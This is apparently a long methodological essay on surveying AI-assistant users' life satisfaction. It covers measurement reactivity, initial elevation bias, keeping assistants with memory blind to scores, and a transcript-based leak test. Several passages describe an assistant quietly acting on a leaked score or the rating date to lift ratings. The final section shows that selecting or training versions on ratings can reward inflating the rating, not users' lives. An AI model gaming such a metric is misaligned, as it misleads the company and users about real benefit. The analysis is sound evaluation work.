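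Her report can also change when her life hasn't. She may have learned what the question is getting at, or felt uneasy the first time and relaxed since. Response shift can have the same effect. Falling effort is a separate problem, because a bored respondent isn't really reporting anything. She taps 7 because she tapped 7 last month, or leaves the email unopened.

These effects come from the question and from her memory of having answered it before, so a paper form posted by a university, with no assistant involved, would have the same problem. A separate channel might make some of them worse. People who chat about their mood every evening would hardly notice one more question about it, while a monthly message from a research team would remind them that they are in a study. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that separation solves every problem.

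### Real change caused by a question

Real change is easiest to show where researchers can count what people do. *The observer in the Pocket* (Allmeta, 2026), a dissertation on food diaries, cites a study in which asking people whether they intended to give blood raised the number who did.

The dissertation also reprints a review and meta-analysis by König and colleagues (2022) of studies that measured health behaviour digitally as it happened, such as with pedometers or phone apps. They screened 11,723 records and found 31 relevant studies, 81% of them about physical activity. They could pool experiments from seven publications, which showed an effect on activity of 0.27 to 0.30 standard deviations. If daily steps had a standard deviation of 3,000 (an invented figure), that would be about 800 to 900 steps a day. The few studies of other behaviours gave mixed results.

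In diet studies, it is hard to tell a real change from a change in reporting. Allmeta describes a study by Whitton and colleagues in which people photographed their food for four days. The energy they recorded fell by 3% a day on average, and by 17% a day in one group. They may have eaten less, or they may have photographed less of what they ate.

Repeated measurement probably changes people's actual life satisfaction less than it changes their step counts, because people can't simply decide to be satisfied with their lives the way they can decide to walk more. Allmeta's own eight-day study of 82 people fits this, since recording affected how much fruit and vegetables they ate but not their snacking, which people find harder to change.

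A user who has to say every month how much she depends on an AI can start relying on it less right away, for example by writing her own emails. If enough people do this, survey participants will become less reliant than other users, and the company will underestimate how much its users depend on the product. This is a reason to ask about reliance less often than about life satisfaction.

### Rating feelings several times a day

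Most of the evidence on how repeated measurement affects reported feelings comes from EMA studies that last a week or two. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. If repetition changes people, nine prompts a day should change them more than three.

Mood showed no trend in either group. Emotional clarity, meaning how well people can identify and label what they feel, rose by 0.05 points a day on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 0.28 points over the week. The rise did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers measured clarity by asking students how easy it was to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating. Tasks usually get easier after twenty repetitions, so the rise could reflect either better self-knowledge or practice with the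 scale.

Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023), in *A mixed-method investigation into measurement reactivity to the experience sampling method*, did find a trend in feelings. They randomly assigned 151 students to answer either 30 or 60 questions, three, six or nine times a day, for 14 days. Positive feelings and self-rated emotional awareness both declined over the two weeks, yet in interviews afterwards students described becoming more aware of their emotions. Neither the length of the questionnaire nor the number of prompts had a consistent effect on these trends, which makes it harder to attribute the declines to repetition. Events in the students' lives could equally explain them.

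Most of the earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues review found no change in positive or negative feelings, but the effect may differ between people. In an experiment by Conner and Reid (2012), people answered one, three or six times a day for 13 days. Ottenstein and colleagues report that people low in depression or neuroticism became happier with frequent prompts, while people high in either became happier with infrequent ones. A frequency that suits one group may therefore be a poor choice for the other, and a survey's overall average alone would not show this.

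Researchers worry most about how repeated measurement affects people with suicidal thoughts. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) prompted 82 such people four times a day for three weeks to rate their positive feelings, negative feelings and suicidal thoughts. The ratings showed no systematic change from the first prompt to the last.

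The feedback afterwards was less reassuring. Of the 58 people who gave it, 13 said the prompts had worsened their mood, and 10 said the prompts had triggered suicidal thoughts. The ratings of those 13 did not get worse over the three weeks, but with so few people, only a large worsening would have been detectable, and a brief drop in mood after each prompt could have passed before the next one. Thirteen people also said their mood had improved. A monthly question about life satisfaction is far milder, but the team running it should still occasionally ask people how answering affects them, because the ratings may not show it.

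Adding a question can also change the answers to other questions. Macintyre, Heron and colleagues (2021), in *Does Assessment Alter Responses?*, surveyed 75 women four times a day for 11 days, and from the fifth day also asked whether they had compared their bodies with other people's. Once these questions appeared, the women reported less pleasant company and fewer episodes of losing control over their eating. Everyone got the new questions on the same day of the study, so the passing of time could explain the difference. Leaving the new questions out for a randomly chosen half of the women would have separated their effect from that of time.

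### First answers that are too high

For decades researchers have noticed that people report more anxiety and symptoms the first time they fill in a questionnaire than the second. The usual explanations were that people join studies when they feel bad and then recover, or that answering repeatedly pushes later reports down. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, tested these explanations in four field experiments with 870, 246, 870 and 141 people. They randomized each person's start date so that on a given day they could compare people answering for the first time with similar people who had answered before.

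The newcomers reported more distress. Shrout and colleagues conclude that first reports are too high, and call this initial elevation. It was larger for inner states than for behaviour, and larger for negative states and physical symptoms than for positive states. *We overstate our negative feelings in surveys, new research shows* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that one group, law graduates facing the bar exam, was more anxious four weeks before the exam than three weeks before, though one would expect anxiety to rise as the exam approached. Graduates who first answered a week after the exam had a similar elevation. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Like Santa's list*, the bias disappeared after the second and third assessments.

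The largest test since then surveyed people over only two days. In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2022) recruited about 2,300 people on Prolific on a Monday and split them at random into two groups. One group filled in a two-minute survey on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, and the other only on Wednesday. The Wednesday averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the 1,856 people who remained.

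| Feeling | Answering for the first time | Answering for the second time | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.36 | 2.02 | 0.33 |
| Negative feelings in general | 2.01 | 1.81 | 0.26 |
| Positive feelings in general | 2.92 | 2.81 | 0.13 |
| Vigour | 2.81 | 2.77 | 0.04 |

All the differences except the one in vigour were statistically significant. A third of a standard deviation is a large difference for two minutes of questions the day before. People on Prolific are used to surveys in general, but that doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

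It isn't clear whether initial elevation is a real change or only a change in reporting. A first survey may make people nervous, so that their anxiety really is higher that day. Shrout and colleagues thought they had excluded this, because students also gave elevated first reports of their roommates' distress. Anvari and colleagues reply that people judge others' feelings partly by their own, so a nervous student may overrate a roommate's distress. The explanation hardly matters to a company tracking a trend, since the first rating isn't comparable with later ones either way. It matters more for a one-off survey, because all of its ratings are first ratings.

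Several studies have looked for initial elevation and found little or no evidence of it. Anvari and colleagues describe an experimental diary study by Arslan and colleagues (2021) that found no sign of it among more than 1,200 women. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* draws its conclusion from seven EMA studies, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no initial elevation with either scale.

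One possible reason is that people in EMA studies have often answered a long questionnaire before their first prompt, so the elevation may appear there rather than in the prompts. Kivelä and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Suicidal thoughts did not fall over the 81 scheduled prompts, but 55 people also filled in a separate questionnaire on suicidal thoughts before and after the three weeks, and their average score fell from 16.4 to 15.1. Initial elevation could explain that drop, but people may also have joined the study at a bad time, or the study may have done them some good.

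Because experiments conflict, nobody can predict how large the elevation will be for a new question in a new group, so subtracting a published figure from the first month's ratings would be a mistake. It's better to measure the elevation in the survey itself.

### How a useless assistant could seem to reduce distress

The numbers in this example are invented. A company releases a new assistant in January and asks users every month to rate their distress from 0 to 10. The assistant has no effect on distress, and the true average stays at 4.0 all year. People's first ratings are 0.5 points too high, their second ratings are 0.1 too high, and later ones are accurate. The company sees averages of 4.5, 4.1 and 4.0, and announces that distress among its users fell by 11% in two months.

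To check this, the company could recruit everyone in January, give everyone the assistant at once, and draw at random who starts the ratings in January, February or March. It would then get these averages:

| Month of first rating | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| February | | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| March | | | 4.5 | 4.1 |

In February, both groups had had the assistant for a month, but people who had answered before averaged 4.1 for distress and newcomers averaged 4.5. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, only the earlier rating can explain the gap, apart from random error. The apparent fall in distress along each row may therefore come at least partly from answering repeatedly.

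The groups' first ratings measure the assistant's effect. They are 4.5 in January, February and March, even though the March group has had the assistant for two months by then. If the assistant had lowered distress by 0.2 points a month, the first ratings would have been 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1.

In symbols, let $y_{g,t}$ be the average rating in month $t$ of the group that started in month $g$, and let $m_k$ be the effect of having answered $k$ times before. If nothing else distorts the ratings,

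$$y_{g,t} = s_t + m_{t-g}$$

Two groups in the same month share $s_t$, so the difference between them contains only the effect of repetition:

$$y_{1,t} - y_{t,t} = m_{t-1} - m_0$$

First ratings share $m_0$, so the difference between them contains only the change in people's state:

$$y_{t,t} - y_{1,1} = s_t - s_1$$

This assumes that a first rating is as elevated in March as in January. It might not be if people who have spent two months telling an assistant how they feel find their first form less strange.

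Dropout can also bias the comparison, because people who start earlier have more chances to quit. In Anvari and colleagues' first experiment, 21.4% of the group that started earlier dropped out, against 17.5% of the other group. They reran the analysis after assigning the highest possible anxiety scores to the 46 people who made up the difference, and the elevation remained. A company can run the same check for its own users who drop out.

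Staggering the start dates requires few people. If distress ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 (an invented figure), about 610 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference between the groups, and everyone else can start in January.

An ordinary control group without the assistant would also expose the error, since its ratings would fall by the same 0.5 points. But this works only if first ratings are equally elevated in both groups. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* warns that first-day response patterns could affect comparisons with a control group. Staggering the start dates within both groups would test whether the elevation is equal.

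A simpler remedy is to discard the first rating or two, which researchers call a run-in or burn-in period. Discarding two ratings from a monthly survey loses two months of data, unless people give those practice ratings within a single week before the series begins. It is uncertain whether practice in one week still helps a month later, but comparing the staggered groups can test that too.

Initial elevation may also make answers to two questions on the same form appear to move in conflicting directions, one improving and the other worsening. In Anvari and colleagues' table, first reports of positive feelings were a little too high and first reports of negative feelings were much too high. If life satisfaction behaves like a positive feeling, a survey that begins when an assistant is released would show a clear fall in distress and a slight fall in satisfaction. An analyst might then wrongly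 conclude that the assistant calms people but makes them slightly less content.

### When people stop trying

Stone presents data from 706 American adults who answered up to 42 EMA prompts in a week, 22,531 in all. Their response times fell by 32% over the week, mostly within the first nine prompts. People read a question more quickly once they know it, so faster answers are not necessarily worse. Stone also cites a comparison of self-reports with objective measurements, in which answers got faster but their quality changed little.

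However, in another study that Stone describes, the share of extremely fast answers, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days. People interviewed after a study lasting many months said they had dealt with the burden by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral.

How carelessness affects an average depends on what careless people do. Suppose true life satisfaction averages 6.8 all year and careless people tap numbers at random, averaging 5. If their share rises from 3% to 8%, the average rating drops by 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 points although nobody's life has changed. If they repeat their January answer instead, they hide real change. Say the true average falls from 6.8 to 6.2, and by December 20% of people are repeating January's number. The December average is then

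$$0.8 \times 6.2 + 0.2 \times 6.8 = 6.32$$

so a fall of 0.6 points appears as 0.48. (Apart from the 3% and 8%, these figures are invented.)

Carelessness is hard to detect on a form with one or two questions. Ticking the same box forty times in a row on a long questionnaire is a clear sign of it, but a user who answers 7 in twelve separate months may simply have a steady life. Response times help a little. Stone suggests attention checks, such as a question with an obvious right answer, but on such a short form the check would take as long as the survey.

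Asking people whether they find a survey tiring isn't enough to tell whether its length is affecting their answers. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, gave 282 students either 33 or 82 questions, three times a day for two weeks. Students given the longer questionnaire did not find it more burdensome or skip it more often, but their mood ratings varied less. They may have been answering in a more routine way without minding the extra questions. A single life question has an advantage here, which a company will gradually lose if it keeps adding questions.

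Missing answers are at least visible. In Kivelä and colleagues' study, people answered 91% of prompts on the first day and 68% on the last. Those with an anxiety disorder answered 75% overall, and the rest 84%. If the same happened in a monthly survey and the gap widened, the remaining respondents would look calmer each month. Stone recommends shorter forms, sensible payment and prompt follow-up of missed answers, because statistics can't fully correct for people dropping out for reasons related to how they feel. Publishing the trend among people who answered every month beside the trend among all respondents would give some warning. If only the second trend improves, people who felt worse have probably been dropping out.

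### Should people see their own past scores?

Many people would like a chart of their year, and refusing seems mean when they supplied the numbers. A chart may also keep them answering. Kivelä and colleagues promised each person a report on their own data after the three weeks, and think this helped them reach an average response rate of 78%, against a median of 70% in earlier studies. They add that money has fairly small effects on response rates. No one in their study was randomly assigned to go without a report, so how much the promise helped is unknown.

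Seeing a past score can influence the next one. A user who sees that she gave a 6 in May has a reason to give 6 again in June, or a 7 if she would like to think she is making progress. Either way, she is rating the change since May instead of answering the question on the form. A falling line could also upset her, and then the chart would have caused a real change. Stone advises researchers to remove feedback from a study when there is evidence that it causes reactivity.

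Pedometer research suggests that seeing a number may matter less than doing something with it. In an experiment by Clemes and Parker that Allmeta describes, people took significantly more steps only when they had to write their counts in a diary, not when they just wore a pedometer with a visible display. But seeing a step count can't change how the device counts, whereas seeing old life ratings could change how a person rates her life next time. Displaying past ratings is therefore riskier than displaying step counts.

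The form should leave out past scores, and people should get the whole chart when the year is over, as Kivelä and colleagues did after three weeks. The invitation should explain this so that nobody feels tricked. Anyone who asks for their scores earlier should get them, and the analyst should note the date and check whether their ratings follow a different pattern afterwards. If the company wants to offer charts all year, it could first show them to a random tenth of respondents and see whether their ratings become flatter or start to climb. Another reason to wait is that users could show the chart to the assistant.

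### From a busy week to a quiet year

The monthly survey takes a year to collect twelve ratings from each user, whereas the students with nine prompts a day reached their twelfth on the second day. Ottenstein and colleagues say their results can't show what happens with fewer than three prompts a day, and Stone calls it speculative to extend his concerns to weekly or monthly surveys.

Some findings should carry over to a monthly survey better than others. Initial elevation can appear with only two ratings, so a monthly survey may well have it, though people could forget enough in a month for the second form to feel new again. Rising emotional clarity probably depends on constant practice, which a monthly form doesn't give. One question every four weeks should bore people much less than 60 questions nine times a day, but a year gives them more time to lose interest, change email address or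 forget they agreed to take part. The effect sizes shouldn't be carried over at all. Many of the participants were also students, who are hardly typical of people who use an assistant for a year.

Longer studies are rarer and harder to interpret. Hasselhorn and colleagues cite one in which depressed patients answered twice a day for five months and their ratings varied less as time went on, but they point out that changes over months may also come from the seasons. Kivelä and colleagues then sent 72 of their participants a weekly questionnaire for a year, which is much closer to a monthly life rating, but their article does not cover the results.

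A company can test this in its own survey by randomly assigning how often people are asked. Most people would answer monthly, and a smaller group only in March, June, September and December. In December the monthly group would give its twelfth rating and the quarterly group its fourth. If the two December averages agree, the eight extra ratings had no detectable effect on the average. If the monthly group's average is 0.2 points higher (an invented figure), the company should trust the quarterly series more and ask less often the following year. As with the card and the outside form, detecting a gap that size takes about 1,400 people in each group.

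## Blinding an assistant that has memory

Past scores can still influence the next rating if the assistant knows them, even when the form leaves them out. Blinding would be easy if the assistant forgot everything at the end of each conversation, but it is much harder when the assistant remembers last month and can read the user's email.

### What an assistant could do with a score

Most simply, the assistant could mention the score. Brian Del Rosario, whose chatbot kept returning to his divorce, had also told it that he was trying to lose weight, and Hindustan Times reports that it brought this up when he wanted a restaurant on a trip. An assistant is at least as likely to bring up a low life rating. Telling a user that she gave a 4 last month may influence her next rating, just as showing her a chart of her past scores would.

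The assistant could also act on the score without mentioning it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a user who once mentions money worries and weeks later gets career advice that favours well-paid jobs, without ever learning why. Likewise, a user wouldn't know why her assistant had become gentler since her last rating. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the reporter that memory definitely affects a chatbot's answers, but that nobody really knows how much.

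The Straits Times' *Her digital AI twin helped her through divorce* shows how far such treatment can go. Sabrina Wang, an entrepreneur in Singapore, built her own assistant. During her divorce, it scheduled social activities to improve her mood and steered her away from emotional topics towards financial news. This may have helped her, and the possibility of such help is the main argument for letting an assistant see scores. But suppose an assistant did the same only in the days before a rating, and only for the 15% of users whose last score was below 5. If their ratings rose by 0.6 points (the 15% and the 0.6 are invented), the overall average would rise by only 0.09, but the unhappiest users would appear to have made a much larger recovery.

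If an assistant is kinder all month because it has seen a user's scores, the survey also becomes less representative. A company surveys a sample of users to learn about millions of others who give no scores, and the people in the sample would no longer be using the same product as everyone else.

### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

A doctor who knows which patients received a new treatment may see more improvement in them than there is. Clinical trials therefore often use a blinded assessor, who rates patients without knowing which treatment they had.

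Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues estimated how much this matters by collecting trials that used both blinded and non-blinded assessors for the same outcome. The comparison is made within each trial, so differences in quality between trials can't explain the gap between the two kinds of assessor. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the results of three such meta-analyses, all of outcomes that require judgement.

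| Kind of outcome | Measure of exaggeration | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as improved or not | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | Difference in standard deviations | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

In all three rows, non-blinded assessors made the new treatment look better than blinded assessors did. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a ratio of 0.64 means non-blinded assessors would find a cut of about 49%, because 0.80 × 0.64 is 0.51. The second row is closest to a life rating, and its difference of 0.23 standard deviations would be about 0.4 points on the British life-satisfaction question.

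*Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, an update by Salazar, Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, covered 66 trials with 9,451 patients. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.71, so the exaggeration was somewhat smaller than in the first row but still large. It was greatest in non-drug trials and in industry-funded trials, and a company's study of its own assistant would be both.

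Comparisons between trials provide weaker evidence than comparisons within them, because trials that blind their assessors probably differ from the rest in other ways too. When four between-trial studies pooled subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as deaths, blinding the assessors made practically no difference (a ratio of 1.01). *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that non-blinded assessors overstate benefits, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials and low certainty from comparisons between them.

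### Where the comparison with trials fails

In a trial, researchers hide the treatment from the person who gives the score. In the monthly survey, the user gives the score, and blinding hides it from the assistant, which resembles the treatment. The figures above show that knowledge can bias even professionals who are trying to be accurate, but they don't show how much an assistant would change its users' ratings if it knew their scores.

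Blinding the assistant also doesn't blind the rater, who knows that she uses it. Trials of talking therapies have the same problem. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 44 of which reported blinded assessors. But half of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in about themselves, and patients usually know whether they have had therapy.

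This matters for any comparison between users and non-users. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who knew which treatment they had received exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations compared with patients who didn't know. That would be about 1.1 points on the British question, far more than any effect the assistant's knowledge of scores is likely to have. Some of that difference may be real improvement, because people who expect to feel better sometimes do. If users expect their assistant to improve their lives, hiding their scores from it won't change that.

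The nearest direct test is the small therapy study by Reese and colleagues, which found no significant difference between ratings therapists saw and ratings they didn't. This suggests that the benefit of blinding could be modest. The case for blinding is that it takes little effort, and a company that skips it can't tell afterwards how much the scores affected the assistant.

### Following a score through the products

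Suppose a user rates her life a 4 on an outside organisation's form, and the number goes into a database the assistant can't open. The number may still reach the assistant in several other ways, and a reader can trace most of them from the companies' help pages.

The assistant is most likely to learn a user's rating from the user herself. She might mention, while asking for a recipe, that she just rated her life a 4. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memories during a conversation, without being asked, and can use them in the next one. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects, but these may not include a life rating, so Claude might save the 4 and omit a remark about depression. Even if it saves neither, it could still find both when a user on a paid plan has it search past chats, which is a separate setting.

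If she regrets telling the assistant her rating, she will find it hard to remove. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so OpenAI advises deleting both, along with any other source. Claude's current system also keeps memories after the chats they came from are deleted. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. For a survey, this could be worse than doing nothing, because the assistant might still act on the rating while the user no longer sees any sign that it has the rating.

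A user could turn memory off around the time of the rating. Claude does not later add conversations held during a pause to its memory, but ChatGPT may create memories from old chats once memory is back on. Asking everyone to turn memory off would also mean surveying people whose assistant retains less than other users' assistants do.

The assistant could also learn her rating through her phone. The iPhone's Health app stores State of Mind entries, in which people log their mood, and the results of depression and anxiety questionnaires, according to Apple's *Understand and use Mental Health Assessments in the Health app*. Other apps can read these entries and add their own, as Apple has shown developers. If the survey organisation saved her rating as a State of Mind entry, any app with the right permission could read it.

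Claude does not seem able to read mood ratings from a user's phone. Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* says Claude can read data on activity, workouts, vital signs, body measurements, sleep and nutrition, but does not list mood. The phone also lets users choose which types of data to share. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes broader access for users in the United States. ChatGPT can use Apple Health, its Android counterpart Health Connect and medical records in any conversation, and can send an update when a new record arrives or a trend changes. OpenAI does not say whether the Apple Health data include State of Mind, but the medical records may well contain a depression score from a doctor's visit.

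ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced health data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data. A score could therefore enter memory if ChatGPT mentions it in an answer and then creates a memory from that conversation. If the user disconnects the health data, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but anything already in a chat stays there until she deletes the chat.

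Email is riskier because survey organisations often send receipts. ChatGPT's memory can draw on a connected Gmail account, so a message thanking her for her answer of 4 would reveal the score. Claude's iPhone features don't read existing email, but Claude can connect to Gmail separately.

A score can also reach the assistant through a shared account or imported memories. When partners share an account, a chatbot may use what one of them said to answer the other. If her husband mentions that his own rating was 8, the assistant may mistake it for hers. Users can move memories from one assistant to another, a feature Anthropic calls experimental, so a score she told ChatGPT in March could reach Claude in June.

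### When the assistant learns that a rating is due

An assistant that knows a rating is due on Sunday can influence it by being especially encouraging on Saturday, even if it has never seen a score. A leaked date may distort the average more than a leaked score. In the earlier example, cheering up the 15% of users with low scores raised the average by 0.09 points, while cheering up every user by 0.2 points would raise it by 0.2.

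Agents that read email will often find the survey date without looking for it. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet's morning briefing draws on the user's inbox and calendar, so the survey invitation could easily appear in it. Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* notes that Duet does not watch accounts continuously, so a user who answers within ten minutes of the invitation's arrival will usually finish before the next check. But the email stays in her inbox, and after three invitations on the first Sunday of the month, the date of the fourth is easy to predict.

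An assistant can learn the rating date from the user's calendar even if nothing in the inbox reveals it. Claude's iPhone app can read calendar events and reminders if the user allows it, so a survey that offers to add a reminder could reveal when the next rating is due.

A notification from the survey organisation's own app stays out of the user's inbox and calendar. People who don't want another app could get a text message, although some agents may be able to read those too. Drawing each person's rating day at random every month makes the day harder to predict, and still sending the form in the morning preserves the overnight gap since the last conversation.

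If email is the only option, the organisation could send the same message every week. The link would lead to the rating in one randomly chosen week of the month and to a short thank-you page in the others. An assistant that read all the messages would learn only that each week had roughly a one in four chance of being the rating week. However, people may stop opening an email that usually gives them nothing to do.

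| Path | Precaution | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Ask after the rating whether the user has discussed her scores with an assistant | She tells it the next day |
| Health data | Never save ratings in a health app | She keeps her own mood log and shares it |
| Email | Leave scores out of every message | The invitation reveals the date |
| Calendar | Offer no calendar entries or reminders | She adds one herself |
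| Shared account | Ask whether anyone else uses the account | The other person mentions a score |
| Memory import | Ask whether she has moved memories between assistants | She doesn't remember doing it |

### A precise definition of blinding

An assistant is blinded if, given what the user has said in conversation, its behaviour does not depend on her score. Suppose two users have had identical conversations with it all year, but one rated her life 3 and the other 8. A blinded assistant must be as likely to give any particular reply to one as to the other. The replies they actually get may still differ, because language models vary their wording at random.

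In symbols, let $A$ be the assistant's behaviour, $H$ what the user has said, $Y$ her scores and $D$ whether a rating is due. Blinding, including blinding to the schedule, requires

$$P(A \mid H, Y, D) = P(A \mid H)$$

Behaviour here includes when the assistant contacts her and what it leaves out, as well as the words it uses.

The definition needs one adjustment for an assistant that also reads other data. If she has let it see how she sleeps, and bad sleep goes with low ratings, its behaviour will depend on her sleep and so be related to her score. That isn't a leak, because it would treat her the same way if she had never filled in the form. $H$ should therefore include everything she has let the assistant see, except material that comes from the survey itself, such as an invitation or a receipt. Another check is to imagine someone secretly changing the 3 in the survey database to an 8.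 A blinded assistant would behave exactly as before.

If a user tells the assistant her score, the score becomes part of $H$. It has leaked in the ordinary sense, but the company's system has not failed, and the assistant can answer her normally. Refusing to discuss the score would be strange, and possibly unkind if she were upset. The survey team should count these disclosures, because a system can meet the definition even when half its users tell the assistant their scores.

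### What the assistant can work out for itself

Blinding the assistant to a user's ratings can't stop it from inferring how she is doing from what she says. If she writes at three in the morning that she can't face work, it can infer that she is probably struggling, whatever she later puts on the form. Wang's assistant had no monthly score, yet it kept bringing up her divorce whenever she seemed stressed, until she deleted its memories of the divorce. A company could prevent such inferences only by making the assistant worse at understanding people.

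There is also less reason to prevent these inferences than to prevent leaked scores. The assistant makes inferences about all its users, surveyed or not, so the effects of those inferences are part of what the survey is supposed to measure, while a leaked score changes the assistant only for people who gave one.

It is uncertain how accurately an assistant can infer well-being from chat. In the *GenAI-DBT* trial of mindfulness chatbots, an assistant that judged from the tone of people's text whether their mood had improved would have been wrong on about a third of days. Those people were talking about their feelings, so a life rating should be harder to guess from conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. But an assistant with a year of memories has far more information than the tone of one session.

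Even a good guess leaves plenty for the score to add. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ and the assistant's best guesses have a correlation of $r$ with them, the typical size of its remaining error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

If the ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.9 points, guesses that correlate with them at 0.5 leave an error of about 1.6 points, and guesses that correlate at 0.8 still leave about 1.1. Blinding would be pointless if the assistant could guess every rating exactly, because it would learn nothing from seeing the scores. Controlling the question's wording and timing would then matter even more.

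### A leak test

A company can test its blinding by giving test accounts made-up scores and checking whether the assistant's behavior differs with the score. It sets up 400 accounts and randomly assigns each a low score of 2 or a high score of 9. It enters the scores in the survey database in the usual way and gives each account the normal invitations, connected apps and reminders. It doesn't write the scores directly into the assistant's memory, because that would create the kind of leak the test is meant to detect.

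A tester or a program then talks to the assistant from each account, following scripts unrelated to the dummy score. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads one transcript per account and guesses whether the score was low or high. Because the scores are random, nothing in the scripts can help the judge. If the judge guesses correctly more often than chance would explain, the assistant must have behaved differently depending on the score.

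Suppose the judge is right about 224 of the 400 transcripts, or 56%. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400} = 0.025$, so

$$z = \frac{0.56 - 0.50}{0.025} = 2.4$$

Guessing would land at least this far from 50%, in either direction, only about 2% of the time, so there is probably a leak. If the assistant gives the score away completely in some transcripts and not at all in the rest, 56% correct means it does so in about 12% of transcripts, because the judge gets half of the others right by luck.

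Trial researchers use a similar calculation, the Bang blinding index, which is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. Guessing at random gives about 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1. The judge above would score 0.12. In a Swiss trial of a massage-like treatment, *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, the outcome assessors' index was 0.09 for the active-treatment group and −0.10 for the control group. Calculating the index separately for each group is also a good idea in a leak test, because a judge who says "high" every time would score 1 for the high accounts and −1 for the low ones without being able to tell them apart.

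If the judge were right on 51% of 400 transcripts, the result would be compatible with chance, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 56%. At 56%, the assistant could be giving the score away in roughly one transcript in eight. With 400 transcripts, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a leak only if the judge's true accuracy is at least about 57%. An 80% chance of detecting an accuracy of 52% would require about 4,900 transcripts.

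A null result also means little unless the judge can spot a leak. To check this, the company can add some accounts in which the tester tells the assistant the dummy score at the start, then remove that part of the transcript before the judge reads it. If the judge can't guess these scores either, the assistant may not be reacting to scores at all, or the judge may be missing the signs. A second judge or a longer series of conversations would help the company tell which is true.

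Transcripts miss some kinds of behaviour. An agent might use the same words with everyone but contact people with low scores more often, so the company should also compare the number and timing of the agent's messages between the two groups. To check whether the rating schedule has leaked to the agent, the company can randomise which accounts have a rating due the next day and have the judge guess which accounts those are instead.

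The result applies only to the paths in the test. A test on accounts with no connected inbox can't detect a leak through email, and a test on week-old accounts is weak evidence about an assistant with a year of memories. The test also can't detect scores that reach the assistant later through training. The company should repeat it whenever it changes the model, the memory system or the apps the assistant can read.

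An assistant may store a score in memory without acting on it. It would pass the test, but the next model might use the score. To find such scores, the company can put an invented name, such as "Larkfield Panel", in the invitations and receipts sent to test accounts, then search the assistant's stored memories for that name. For Claude, a tester can search the data exports that users can request, because Anthropic includes all memory data in them. ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, so OpenAI would have to search its own systems.

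If either check finds a leak, the company can repeat that check with one connection switched off at a time. If the judge's accuracy falls from 56% to 50% when the inbox is disconnected, the leak probably comes through email, although confirming such a small difference requires several thousand transcripts.

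## When scores return through training and product decisions

Suppose an assistant passes the leak test, and its maker receives only two averages from the survey organisation. Users of version A rate their lives at 6.9 and users of version B at 7.0 (invented figures), so the company releases B to everyone. B is still blinded, because it has no access to any user's score. But the company chose B because of the scores, so everyone now has an assistant with whatever habits raised the average.

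A company can also use the scores to choose between system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A prompt is quick to rewrite, so the company could compare dozens in a year. Or it can use the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give replies like those that scored high. In each case, the next assistant behaves in whatever way raised the ratings, and the effects build up if the company repeats the process.

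### Why selection can favour the rating over the life

The company can't tell from a score of 7.0 how Version B produced it. It may have helped people find better jobs. It may also have ended every evening chat with a list of things that went well, so that users woke up cheerful on rating day. Or it may have told users so often how lucky they were that they began to call a 5 a 7.

Changes that affect only the rating are probably easier to find. An assistant can do little about a user's rent or her mother's illness, but it can change the tone of every conversation. Suppose each candidate version improves users' lives by $g$ points and shifts how they rate their lives by $b$ points. (The additive model counts a lasting change of standards as part of the person's current state, but a company choosing a product should count it under $b$.) If $g$ and $b$ vary independently among candidates, following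 bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_b$, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

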